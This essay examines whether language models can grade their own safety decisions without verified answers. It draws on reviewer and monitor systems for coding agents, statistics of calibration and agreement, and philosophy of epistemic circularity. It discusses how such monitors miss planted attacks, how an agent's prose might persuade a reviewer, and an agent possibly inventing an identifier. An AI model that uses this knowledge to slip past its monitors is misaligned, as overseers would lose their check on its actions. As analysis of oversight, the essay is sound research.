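# Can a Model Reliably Grade Its Own Past Safety Decisions Without External Ground Truth?

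## What it means for a model to grade its own safety decisions

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text in response to its input. Companies run such models as chatbots and as agents, which can use software tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. In both roles, models regularly make choices that could harm someone. Developers and users then often ask a model itself whether a choice was safe. The answer is easy to get but much harder to evaluate, because usually nobody has a verified answer to compare it with.

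A safety decision is a model's choice to comply, refuse, act, stop or escalate to a human where harm is possible. A self-grade is the model's later judgment of whether that decision was safe or correct. Ground truth is a verified answer about whether the decision was safe, and it must come from a source other than the grader.

A chatbot might refuse to tell a user what dose of paracetamol damages the liver. The user might be thinking of self-harm, or might be a parent whose child has just got into the medicine cabinet, in which case the refusal withholds urgent information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer model that approves or blocks what the company's coding agent, Claude Code, tries to do. In one of its examples, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a software project). The agent listed the branches on the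 shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The wording of a decision does not settle whether it was right. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents over long interactions, sorts each run into safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or indeterminate, the last for runs that a technical failure cut short. A correct refusal and an over-refusal can be worded identically, because the difference is whether the policy in force allowed the request. A grader that checks only whether the paracetamol refusal sounds careful therefore cannot determine whether it was correct.

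### When nobody has the right answer

Ground truth can be missing because nobody observed the outcome. When a model refuses a request, no one finds out what the user would have done with the answer. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. Once a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns how that defendant would have behaved if released. The cases with observed outcomes are not a random sample, so a grader's accuracy on them can be a misleading guide to its accuracy on the rest. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) finds the same problem in neurology, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes can be observed. For the other patients, its evaluation relies on experts' guesses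 about what would have happened.

The problem in the branch deletion is different. What the user meant and whether colleagues still needed the branches are matters of fact, but neither fact was in the text the grader had. Models often lack such information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, notes that an assistant running inside another firm's software cannot know whether a separate end user exists. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's words authorised the action.

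Or the norm may be in dispute. Suppose everyone knows that the person asking about paracetamol was a curious, healthy adult. Some careful people would still say that a chatbot should give the figure along with a helpline number, and others would say that it should never give the figure. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when it has more than one defensible answer. The usual practice is to combine several people's ratings into one "gold label" and score the model judge against it. In a test of five commercial models rating the toxicity of text, this practice selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed several acceptable ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) likewise reports that pooled labels often make model judges appear to match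 or surpass humans on items where the humans disagree.

When a reviewer makes a mistake because it lacks a fact, more information can fix it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence of how much this helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fed synthetic attacks to the reviewer, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public and what state its files are in. The share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, it caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Some of the gain may have come from rules about handling data rather than from facts, since the added context included both.

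More information helps less with unobserved outcomes. A developer can follow up on decisions that had visible effects, for example by checking whether anyone complained about lost branches. But it cannot observe what would have happened if the model had decided differently, and any estimate of that rests on assumptions that the developer cannot test with the data. Information cannot settle a disputed norm at all, unless the dispute comes from a vague question that fuller instructions would clear up. Otherwise, someone with the authority has to choose a rule. Asif and colleagues do this by writing a policy for each scenario. "Safe" then means "allowed by this policy", which can be checked, though people can still dispute whether the policy is a good one.

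### What a model has to go on when it looks back

A language model reconsidering a decision works from its context, whereas a person can draw on memories of making the decision. The context is the text that the surrounding software supplies with each request, plus whatever the model has written so far in reply. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the context to working memory and gives a limit of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's current models. A conversation is a list of messages, each labeled with its source, such as user, assistant (the model) or tool. A turn is everything one party contributes before another party's turn begins.

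OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless" in its developer guide. The model sees earlier turns only because the software resends them, or stores and reinserts them, so a model that reviews its past decision is rereading a transcript. The software also labels who wrote each message, and OpenAI's specification explicitly lets developers submit assistant messages that the assistant never wrote. A model can therefore find a deletion command in its context that is labeled as its own but came from another system.

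Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Users often cannot read all of it, and the model may not have it later either. By default, Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning in the conversation for the company's recent models but removes it for older ones. Software may also cut or summarise the older parts of a long conversation. A model grading yesterday's decision to delete a branch may therefore have only the command, without the reasoning behind it.

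### Four ways to ask for the grade

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. In same-turn grading, the model produces an action and its grade in a single response, such as a delete command and a rating of its risk. In later-turn grading, the command is in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks the model to rate it. In fresh-context grading, a new conversation begins with the command in the user's message for the model to assess. In a fourth arrangement, a different model grades the command, which is no longer self-grading but is the natural comparison for it.

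A reviewer with a fresh context may still be the same model as the agent it reviews. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, hands requests to leave its restricted workspace to a "separate agent". They argue that the main agent, which is trained to finish the task, is under pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle, while the reviewer has only the approval to decide. This argument supports separating the roles, but the two agents can still run on the same model, depending on which one the user has picked for the main work. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of self-preservation in agents, deliberately separates the models as well. It uses Claude Haiku 5.5 as its main judge but switches to GPT-6 Luna for Haiku's own episodes, so that no model judges itself.

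These arrangements also change what the grader can read, which makes comparisons difficult. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's prose, because that prose might persuade it to make a bad decision. As a result, if the user never named a particular job on a computing cluster, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares conversations with and without the model's earlier replies, notes that removing the replies also changes the length of the context and the position of every message. A different result therefore does not prove that the replies caused the difference.

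In any of these arrangements, grading can be on-policy, meaning the model judges what it has just generated, or off-policy, meaning the material comes from another source. A developer who tests a grader on a fixed file of other systems' actions is testing it off-policy, and experiments that compare the arrangements show that the result may not hold for on-policy grading.

All of this is already in routine use. Khullar and colleagues mention coding agents that review their own changes before merging them into the main project, and assistants that decide whether their own proposed actions are safe to run. Review by a model became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In training, some developers have a model criticise and rewrite its own answers, then train it on the rewrites. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre,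 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reads OpenAI's coding sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. Several of these systems are self-grading only in a loose sense, since one model may be checking another from the same company.

### What "reliable" could mean

"Reliable" can refer to any of five properties of a grader, and a grader can have one without another.

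Sensitivity is the share of unsafe decisions that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe ones that it passes. A grader that flags everything has perfect sensitivity and no specificity. Real systems trade one for the other. The quick first stage of Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones, so its specificity was 91.5% and its sensitivity about 93%. Adding a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first has flagged raised specificity to 99.6% and lowered sensitivity to 83%. The sensitivity figures are based on just 52 real cases, because someone first has to catch an agent doing something dangerous and label it.

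Many graders give a score instead of a yes or no. Discrimination is then the ability to score good cases above bad ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely a grader's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a grader is well calibrated, about 90% of the decisions it rates as 90% likely to be safe turn out safe.

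Suppose a grader gives every safe decision a 98% chance of being safe and every unsafe one 95%. Its AUROC is 1 because it ranks every safe decision above every unsafe one, but its calibration is poor because none of the decisions it rated 95% were safe. If the software blocks only decisions rated below 50%, the grader's sensitivity is zero. A cutoff of 96% would block every unsafe decision and no safe ones, but choosing it requires some decisions whose true status is already known. A grader can also be perfectly calibrated without helping to find unsafe decisions. If 95% of decisions are safe and it rates every one 95%, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5.

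Medical statisticians have complained about this mismatch for years, and *Calibration*, an article on medical risk prediction, observes that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. Models that assess their own work can also separate successes from failures better than chance while misjudging how likely they are to be right. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), where agents judged their own progress on physical tasks, the self-assessments were generally overconfident, yet pooled AUROC was above chance for all eight models, from 0.53 to 0.93. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found strong discrimination and poor calibration when models assessed their own answers to maths and trivia questions. Poor calibration is probably easier to repair than poor discrimination. *EmbodiedMonitor* replaces each confidence q with σ(a·logit(q) + b), where σ is the logistic function, logit is its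 inverse and a is not negative. As long as a is above zero, this adjusts the confidences without changing their order. However, fitting a and b also requires cases with known answers.

Repeatability is whether the grader returns the same verdict on the same case. Anyone can measure it without ground truth, which is not true of the other properties in this list, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right. A judge that always picked the first of two answers would give the same verdict every time it saw them in the same order. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges, many of them on comparisons of two answers shown in both orders. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored at least 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, yet strongly favoured an answer based on its position in the pair.

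### A thousand decisions

Suppose a model has made 1,000 safety decisions, 50 of which were unsafe, and its self-grades have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 40 of the 50 unsafe decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the 950 safe ones, or about 48.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 88 | about 912 | 1,000 |

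Fewer than half of the alarms are true, even though both percentages seemed good. People tend to get this wrong. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test that is positive in about 86% of men with prostate cancer. That figure does not mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer, though it is natural to think so. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that, for medical tests, the share of positive results that are true also depends on how common the disease is. The same applies to the grader's alarms. If only 5 of the 1,000 decisions had been unsafe, the same grader would raise 4 true alarms and about 50 false ones.

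Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the grader is right about 94% of the time, while one that passed every decision without reading it would be right 95% of the time.

Without ground truth, we can see only the bottom row of the table, which shows 88 decisions flagged and 912 passed. Treating every flagged decision as unsafe gives a rate of 8.8%, when the true rate is 5%, and correcting that estimate requires a sample of decisions that people have labelled. A perfect grader reviewing 88 unsafe decisions would have produced the same row, and so would a grader that flagged 88 decisions at random.

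## Whether a judge can vouch for its own reliability

The number of decisions a grader flags does not show whether the grader is accurate, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs other evidence of its accuracy. Asking the grader is not enough, because an unreliable grader could also call itself reliable. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest, when a dishonest man would also say yes. *Epistemic Circularity*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses its title phrase for the general problem of defending a source of belief with premises that come from the same source.

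Applied to grades, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A grade supports a conclusion only if there is reason to trust the grader.
- The only evidence about the grader is more of its own grades.
- Evidence that presupposes the grader's reliability cannot establish it.
- Therefore, self-grading cannot establish that the grader is reliable.

The conclusion is only that the grader's own grades could not establish that it is excellent, even if it is. Each premise is still open to serious objections.

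### The gas gauge

The standard illustration is an example that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne has a car with a working gas gauge, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out how she reasons each time she looks at it:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge matches the tank.

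She reads the gauge and assumes the tank is at the level it shows, so she counts the reading and the level as a match. After many days and many different readings, she has a long list of matches and no mismatches, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Now suppose that the gauge is faulty and reads a quarter of a tank too high.

| Day | Actual level | Gauge reading | Level Roxanne believes | Her log |
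|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3/4 | full | full | match |
| Tuesday | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | match |
| Wednesday | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | match |

Roxanne's log shows a perfect record even though the gauge is wrong every day. The gauge is accurate when its reading, g, equals the true level, t. Roxanne cannot see t, so she compares g with the level she believes, b. But she took b from the gauge, so she is only checking whether g = g, which is true however inaccurate the gauge is.

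Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. Generalising too quickly can't be the whole problem with it, because Titelbaum has a version that involves no generalising. Suppose Roxanne knows beforehand that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. Then a single reading gives her one "match", from which she can deduce that the gauge is always right.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends beyond gauges. It affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable, because such theories make knowledge of reliability too easy to get. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) retells one of Cohen's examples. Cohen's son wants a red table and worries that the one in the shop is really white, with red lights shining on it. His father reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white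 table under red lights. Each step seems harmless, but a white table under red lights would have looked the same, so the boy still has no reason to stop worrying.

### Does trust have to come first?

The main objection to requiring a reason to trust the grader comes from reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a working gauge is enough to justify Roxanne's belief that her tank is full, whether or not she knows that the gauge works. By the same reasoning, a reliable grader's verdicts would be good evidence even if nobody had checked the grader.

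*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gives a strong argument against the extra requirement. Suppose that seeing a tree doesn't justify believing in the tree unless we also have a justified belief that sight is reliable. By the same logic, we would need another justified belief that this combination is reliable, and so on forever. At some point a source has to justify a belief without a further belief that the source is reliable, and Alston sees no reason why that point shouldn't be the first one. Work on reliabilism continues. *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* (Beddor, 2026) proposes combining it with Bayesianism, which treats belief as a matter of probabilities.

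Vogel meant Roxanne as a counterexample to reliabilism. She uses a reliable process at every step, so a reliabilist seems forced to say that she has learned that her gauge is reliable. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that fairly modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to block the objection. That may well save reliabilism, but it does so by agreeing with the circularity argument that Roxanne's log cannot establish the gauge's reliability.

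Reliabilism also offers little help to someone who has yet to decide whether to use the gauge. On this view, the readings give her good reason to believe things if the gauge is reliable, but she wants to know whether it is. Alston conceded this in a 1993 book quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that the same could be said of a crystal ball, and that to answer the question this way "is to offer a stone instead of bread". So I would narrow the premise to say that an unchecked grade may be good evidence, but nobody can tell that it is without some reason to trust the grader.

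### Evidence from somewhere else

The claim that a grader's own grades are the only evidence about it seems too strong, partly because a source can contradict itself. If the gauge jumps from full to empty and back while the car is parked, Roxanne knows that something is wrong without opening the tank. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman similarly argued that if our eyes were randomly unreliable, they would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would stop trusting them.

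But errors can be systematic. A gauge that always reads a quarter too high can give consistent readings for years. Contradictions can show that a source is unreliable, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it is reliable. How much weaker depends on how likely the source is to repeat its mistakes.

Failed predictions are better evidence. If the gauge reads half full and the car runs out of gas a mile later, Roxanne has learned something from the engine that she could not have learned from the gauge. Alston considers a similar defence of sense perception, that theories based on observation make successful predictions, but he objects that we have to use perception to find out whether a prediction succeeded. He calls a source "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source, and he thinks perception and memory are plausible examples.

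A gas gauge is not basic in this sense, because Roxanne can check it by putting a dipstick in the tank. Once she does, the premise is false of her gauge, but any evidence that the gauge is reliable then comes from the dipstick rather than the gauge itself. The premise is best read as describing only some graders, those that nobody has checked independently or nobody can.

*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* accepts that it is foolish to confirm a crystal ball by consulting it, and dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable solely because he says so. But it argues that when a witness gives a rich body of testimony, a critical listener can use that testimony to judge him. This seems right, since a long and detailed story could be wrong in many places. But the listener also draws on her own knowledge of how the world works, so the evidence for the witness's reliability doesn't come from him alone.

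### When circular support is acceptable

Alston's paper is also the best-known attack on the idea that circular evidence can never establish reliability. He imagines collecting a large sample of beliefs based on perception, looking to see whether each is true, and finding that 97% are. The premises don't include the conclusion that perception is reliable, so the argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense. The person making it relies on perception only to gather the data.

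Whether the argument works then depends on what "presupposes" means. If we needed justification for trusting perception before we could accept any of the data, we could never begin the argument. Alston thinks we need only trust perception in practice. Suppose that when there seems to be a tree, we are justified in believing there is one, as long as we have no strong reason to think otherwise. Then the data can be justified before the conclusion is, and can be used to justify it.

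He accepts that such an argument has limits. It can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since that person will reject the data too. And someone who insists on proving every premise will soon have to assume that perception is reliable, which makes the argument circular in the ordinary logical sense.

James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that we must accept some bootstrapping, because any theory that rules it out leads to scepticism. If we can't learn from a source until we know it is reliable, and can't know that until we have learned that some of the beliefs it gives us are true, we never learn anything. Michael Bergmann's 2004 account limits the use of circular support when a source is in doubt. Someone who believes that her colour vision is faulty, or who has considered the matter and suspended judgment, loses her justification for all her beliefs about colour and can't regain it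 by appealing to those beliefs.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Roxanne's case is awkward for Bergmann because she has no doubts about her gauge. She has never thought about it, yet her log still looks worthless, so doubt can't be the whole explanation of what goes wrong.

Van Cleve's argument is strong for perception and memory, because we have nothing else to check them with, but much weaker for a gauge. If Roxanne can't bootstrap, she has to find a dipstick, but she doesn't lose all her knowledge of the world. Moreover, anyone who seriously asks whether a particular judge is reliable has usually suspended judgment about its reliability already, and Bergmann agrees that circular support fails in that case. The premise is doubtful as a general law, but I think it holds for a judge whose reliability is in question and which someone could in principle check by other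 means.

### An inquiry that cannot come out badly

None of this explains why bootstrapping is so unconvincing. Titelbaum's suggestion is that Roxanne runs no risk. Before she starts, she can work out that she will end up with a perfect log, whatever the gauge is like. He calls an inquiry into a claim a "no-lose investigation" when three conditions hold:

- The person does not yet have justification for the claim.
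- She knows that the inquiry will not give her justification for rejecting it.
- She knows that if the claim is true, the inquiry will give her justification for it.

He argues that no correct theory of justification would allow such a thing, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. One of his examples is a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, which must be true if he has had any and convincingly made up if he hasn't. The jester will obey because the penalty for disobedience is death. The king then spends a long evening listening to stories that all happen to be true. He has still learned nothing about whether the rumour is true, since he would have heard much the same if it were false.

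Vogel anticipated this diagnosis and objected that the process by which I learn that I am conscious could never lead me to conclude that I'm not, yet I do know that I am conscious. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet his conditions, because I am never both able to investigate whether I am conscious and without justification for believing that I am, whereas Roxanne did start out without justification for her belief. Titelbaum also notes that the underlying idea is older than the puzzle. Karl Popper held that a theory can be tested only if it could be shown to be false, and Robert Nozick held that we know something only if we would not have believed it had it been false.

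A favorable review of one's own conduct is evidence of good conduct only if the review could have been unfavorable.

Passing the test is not enough, though. Someone who reviewed her decisions by rolling a die, and condemned one whenever she rolled a six, could certainly get a bad verdict. Bayes's theorem shows what is missing:

odds after a good verdict = odds before × P(good verdict | good decision) / P(good verdict | bad decision)

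A review that always approves has a probability of 1 on both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so its approval leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of the die, which has 5/6 on both. A good verdict counts in a decision's favour only if a bad verdict would have been more likely for a bad decision than for a good one.

### Learning that one is probably biased

Unlike Roxanne, who knew nothing about her gauge's accuracy, a judge may have evidence about its own accuracy, and that evidence may be unfavorable. Elga (2003), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, starts from psychologists' findings that most people rate their own abilities and prospects too highly. He argues that anyone who learns this should lower their opinion of themselves, because people's beliefs shouldn't conflict with what they reasonably think their evidence supports.

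Elga argues that people should apply statistics about people in general to themselves. A pilot who hears in mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high, for example, should lower her estimate of her altitude even if she has found no fault in her own altimeter. Elga agrees that people overrate themselves partly by choosing flattering standards, as when drivers judge driving by whichever trait they have, such as caution or decisiveness. But this can't explain why people also overestimate how quickly they will recover from an illness.

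He then admits that his own self-assessment barely changed. He could correct it while thinking about the research in his office, but the correction vanished as soon as he went to make dinner or write a paper. The best he can offer is to waver between the uncorrected and corrected views, switching to the corrected one whenever the question comes up.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, examines what such a correction requires of us. In the cases he discusses, higher-order evidence is evidence that one's own thinking has gone wrong. He imagines taking part in an experiment with a drug that ruins people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. The 80% of people it affects feel normal but almost always get the answers wrong. He is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and he correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then he learns that the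 drug was in his coffee.

Christensen thinks he should now become much less confident, even if he is among the 20% who are immune. People affected by the drug could argue, with just as much conviction as he could, that their answer is plainly right, that affected people get it wrong, and that they must therefore be immune. To take the news about the drug seriously, he has to set aside some of his original reasons, even though they are conclusive.

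Christensen reports that the people he has asked disagree, with some staying fully confident in the answer and others going no higher than 20%. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that the proposal to treat our own reasoning like any other instrument can't coherently explain the loss of confidence when we are unsure what rationality itself requires.

White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks what treating opinions like thermometer readings would mean when two people disagree. It seems that I couldn't favour my opinion over yours unless I already had reason to think mine more accurate. White suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that our position may not be quite that bad.

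A judge that accepts that a correction is due still needs an estimate of its size. A pilot who has heard only that altimeters read high doesn't know whether to subtract 50 feet or 1,000. Roush's *Second Guessing* develops a framework for taking account of information about one's own reliability, but someone has to supply that information. In Christensen's example, the 80% came from experimenters who knew the answers to the puzzles and had tested other people. A judge that tries to estimate the figure alone has to use the same judgment that is in question.

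Even good information about a judge's own bias may not be enough to correct it. Christensen also imagines a psychologist telling him that he underestimates people with certain accents, that any attempt to compensate will fail, and that he won't be able to stop forming such opinions. His only rational option may then be to accept that his judgments are biased while continuing to make them.

The model from the earlier example could have flagged any of its 1,000 decisions, and it flagged 88. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, each pass multiplies the odds that the decision was safe by 95/20, or 4.75. But the model can't get those two percentages from its grades. If it compares the grades with its own view of which decisions were unsafe, it will mark every flag and every pass correct, as in Roxanne's log.

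Now suppose the model receives evidence that it is probably too lenient with itself. Its 88 flags are consistent with a sensitivity of 80%, where it caught 40 of 50 unsafe decisions and raised 48 false alarms. They are also consistent with a sensitivity of only 40%, where it caught about 43 of 107 and raised 45 false alarms. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether about 10 or about 64 of the 912 decisions it passed were unsafe, and the model has already judged all 912 to be safe.

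## What agreement between repeated grades shows

A model cannot work out its error rates from one set of grades, but it can grade the same decisions again, and other models can grade them too. Counting how often the verdicts match requires no verified answers, and under certain assumptions these counts are enough to calculate each grader's accuracy. The assumptions fail for repeated runs of one model and are doubtful even for models from different companies.

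### Calculating accuracy without answers

Suppose two graders each label decisions as safe or unsafe. Grader 1 is right with probability p₁, whether the decision is safe or not, and grader 2 is right with probability p₂. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that learning that one grader is wrong about a decision doesn't change the chance that the other is. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

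a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Here 2p − 1 measures how far a grader is above chance. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect grader.

Two graders give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. If they agree on 74% of decisions, their accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 1.0 and 0.74, or about 0.85 each. A third grader brings two more agreement rates, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Say that graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of decisions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of 2a − 1 are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve grader 1 and dividing by the other gives

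(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for grader 2 and 0.7 for grader 3.

But 0.64 also has a square root of −0.8. Graders with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often as these three, because they would be wrong wherever these are right. The calculation therefore works only if we assume the graders beat chance. That assumption about accuracy is usually reasonable, but the agreement rates can't support it.

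Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knows the true entries. Their procedure starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdict, and uses them to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the underlying model as widely used for combining labels from many online workers, and says its key assumption is that the workers' responses are independent given the true label.

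A real grader's sensitivity usually differs from its specificity, which adds unknowns. With two graders there are five: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of decisions that are unsafe. The two verdicts can combine in only four ways, and the four frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent numbers. With three graders, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

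In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) found that two tests can be enough to estimate error rates if both are used on two populations with different rates of disease, provided each test has the same error rates in both populations. They compared two tuberculosis tests in a school district and a sanatorium, where they estimated that about 3% and 72% of people, respectively, had the disease. They calculated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

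*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the method to machine-learning predictions, using groups of cases with different scores as the two populations. A developer could try something similar by running two safety graders on ordinary sessions and on sessions with planted attacks. But planted attacks may be easier or harder to spot than natural failures, so the graders' error rates could differ between the two populations.

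### Graders that share their mistakes

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence between tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example gave the assumption less support, because both tests looked for a skin reaction on the arm, and the check against confirmed patients covered missed cases but not false alarms. Two runs of one language model have even more in common than those two skin tests.

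Suppose that graders 1 and 2 are identical runs of a model with an accuracy of 0.7, and grader 3 is a different model with an accuracy of 0.8 and independent errors. Graders 1 and 2 always agree, and each agrees 62% of the time with grader 3. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 1.0 for each of the identical runs and 0.62 for grader 3, although grader 3 is the most accurate.

| Graders | True accuracies | Agreement rates (1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Calculated accuracies |
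|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent graders | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Two identical runs and an outsider | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.00, 0.62, 0.62 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.62 |
| Two similar runs and an outsider | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.90, 0.62, 0.62 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.63 |

In the last row, the two runs disagree on one decision in ten, and the results are still badly wrong. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studied this problem in medicine. When two observers tend to make the same mistakes, both appear more accurate than they are, and an independent third observer appears less accurate.

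Adding graders allows a partial test of independence. Four graders have six pairwise agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so different trios can yield conflicting estimates, which would show that some assumption is wrong. Four identical runs never produce a conflict, because every trio gives each run an estimated accuracy of 1.0.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a general version of this point. It considers two models judging pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, where exactly one claim in each pair is true. Suppose both models accept the first claim and reject the second. Both are right if the first claim is true and wrong if the second is true, but their verdicts are the same in either case. No statistic computed from the verdicts alone can therefore show how often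 the models are wrong together in this way. Agreement between graders gets around the circularity argument only if there are other grounds for believing that they err independently.

### Asking the same model again

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed a method called self-consistency for improving answers to reasoning problems. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, with some randomness in each, and the software returns the most common final answer. The term now also refers to the degree of agreement among the answers, which developers use as a confidence score and as a training reward.

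Whether voting helps depends on how the grader's errors are spread across decisions. If a grader has a 70% chance of being right on every decision, two runs agree only 58% of the time, but the majority of eleven runs is right about 92% of the time. If it is instead always right on 70% of decisions and always wrong on the rest, its runs always agree and voting leaves its accuracy at 70%.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by asking each question 50 times. One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs on 77% of these questions, counting a question separately for each person who asked it. In those cases the majority answer was right only 52% of the time, compared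 with 48% across all the questions. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version, was about as accurate overall but reached 80% agreement less often. When it did, its majority answer was right 64% of the time.

In this study, agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but the correlations were modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. Some questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are. A smaller test on newer models from Anthropic gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

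Part of this agreement did not depend on the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across the orders on only 35% of them. The model also tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained. Repeating a grade with the options reordered is therefore a harder test than repeating it unchanged.

Counting matches is more difficult when graders write explanations, because two explanations can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a solution in *Nature*. Their method samples several answers, ten in most of their experiments, and uses a language model to sort them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The method then computes the entropy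 of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. In a simpler version, P(c) is just the share of the sampled answers in that group.

Suppose a model reviews the branch deletion from the earlier example ten times. Seven times it concludes, in various words, that the user authorised the deletion, and three times it concludes that the user meant only the local copies. The entropy is about 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two conclusions. If the model reached the same conclusion all ten times, the entropy would be zero.

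Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the exact wording. The grouping step can go wrong. In one example, it separated answers that gave only the year 1998 from answers that gave the full date, which made the model look uncertain about something it had right.

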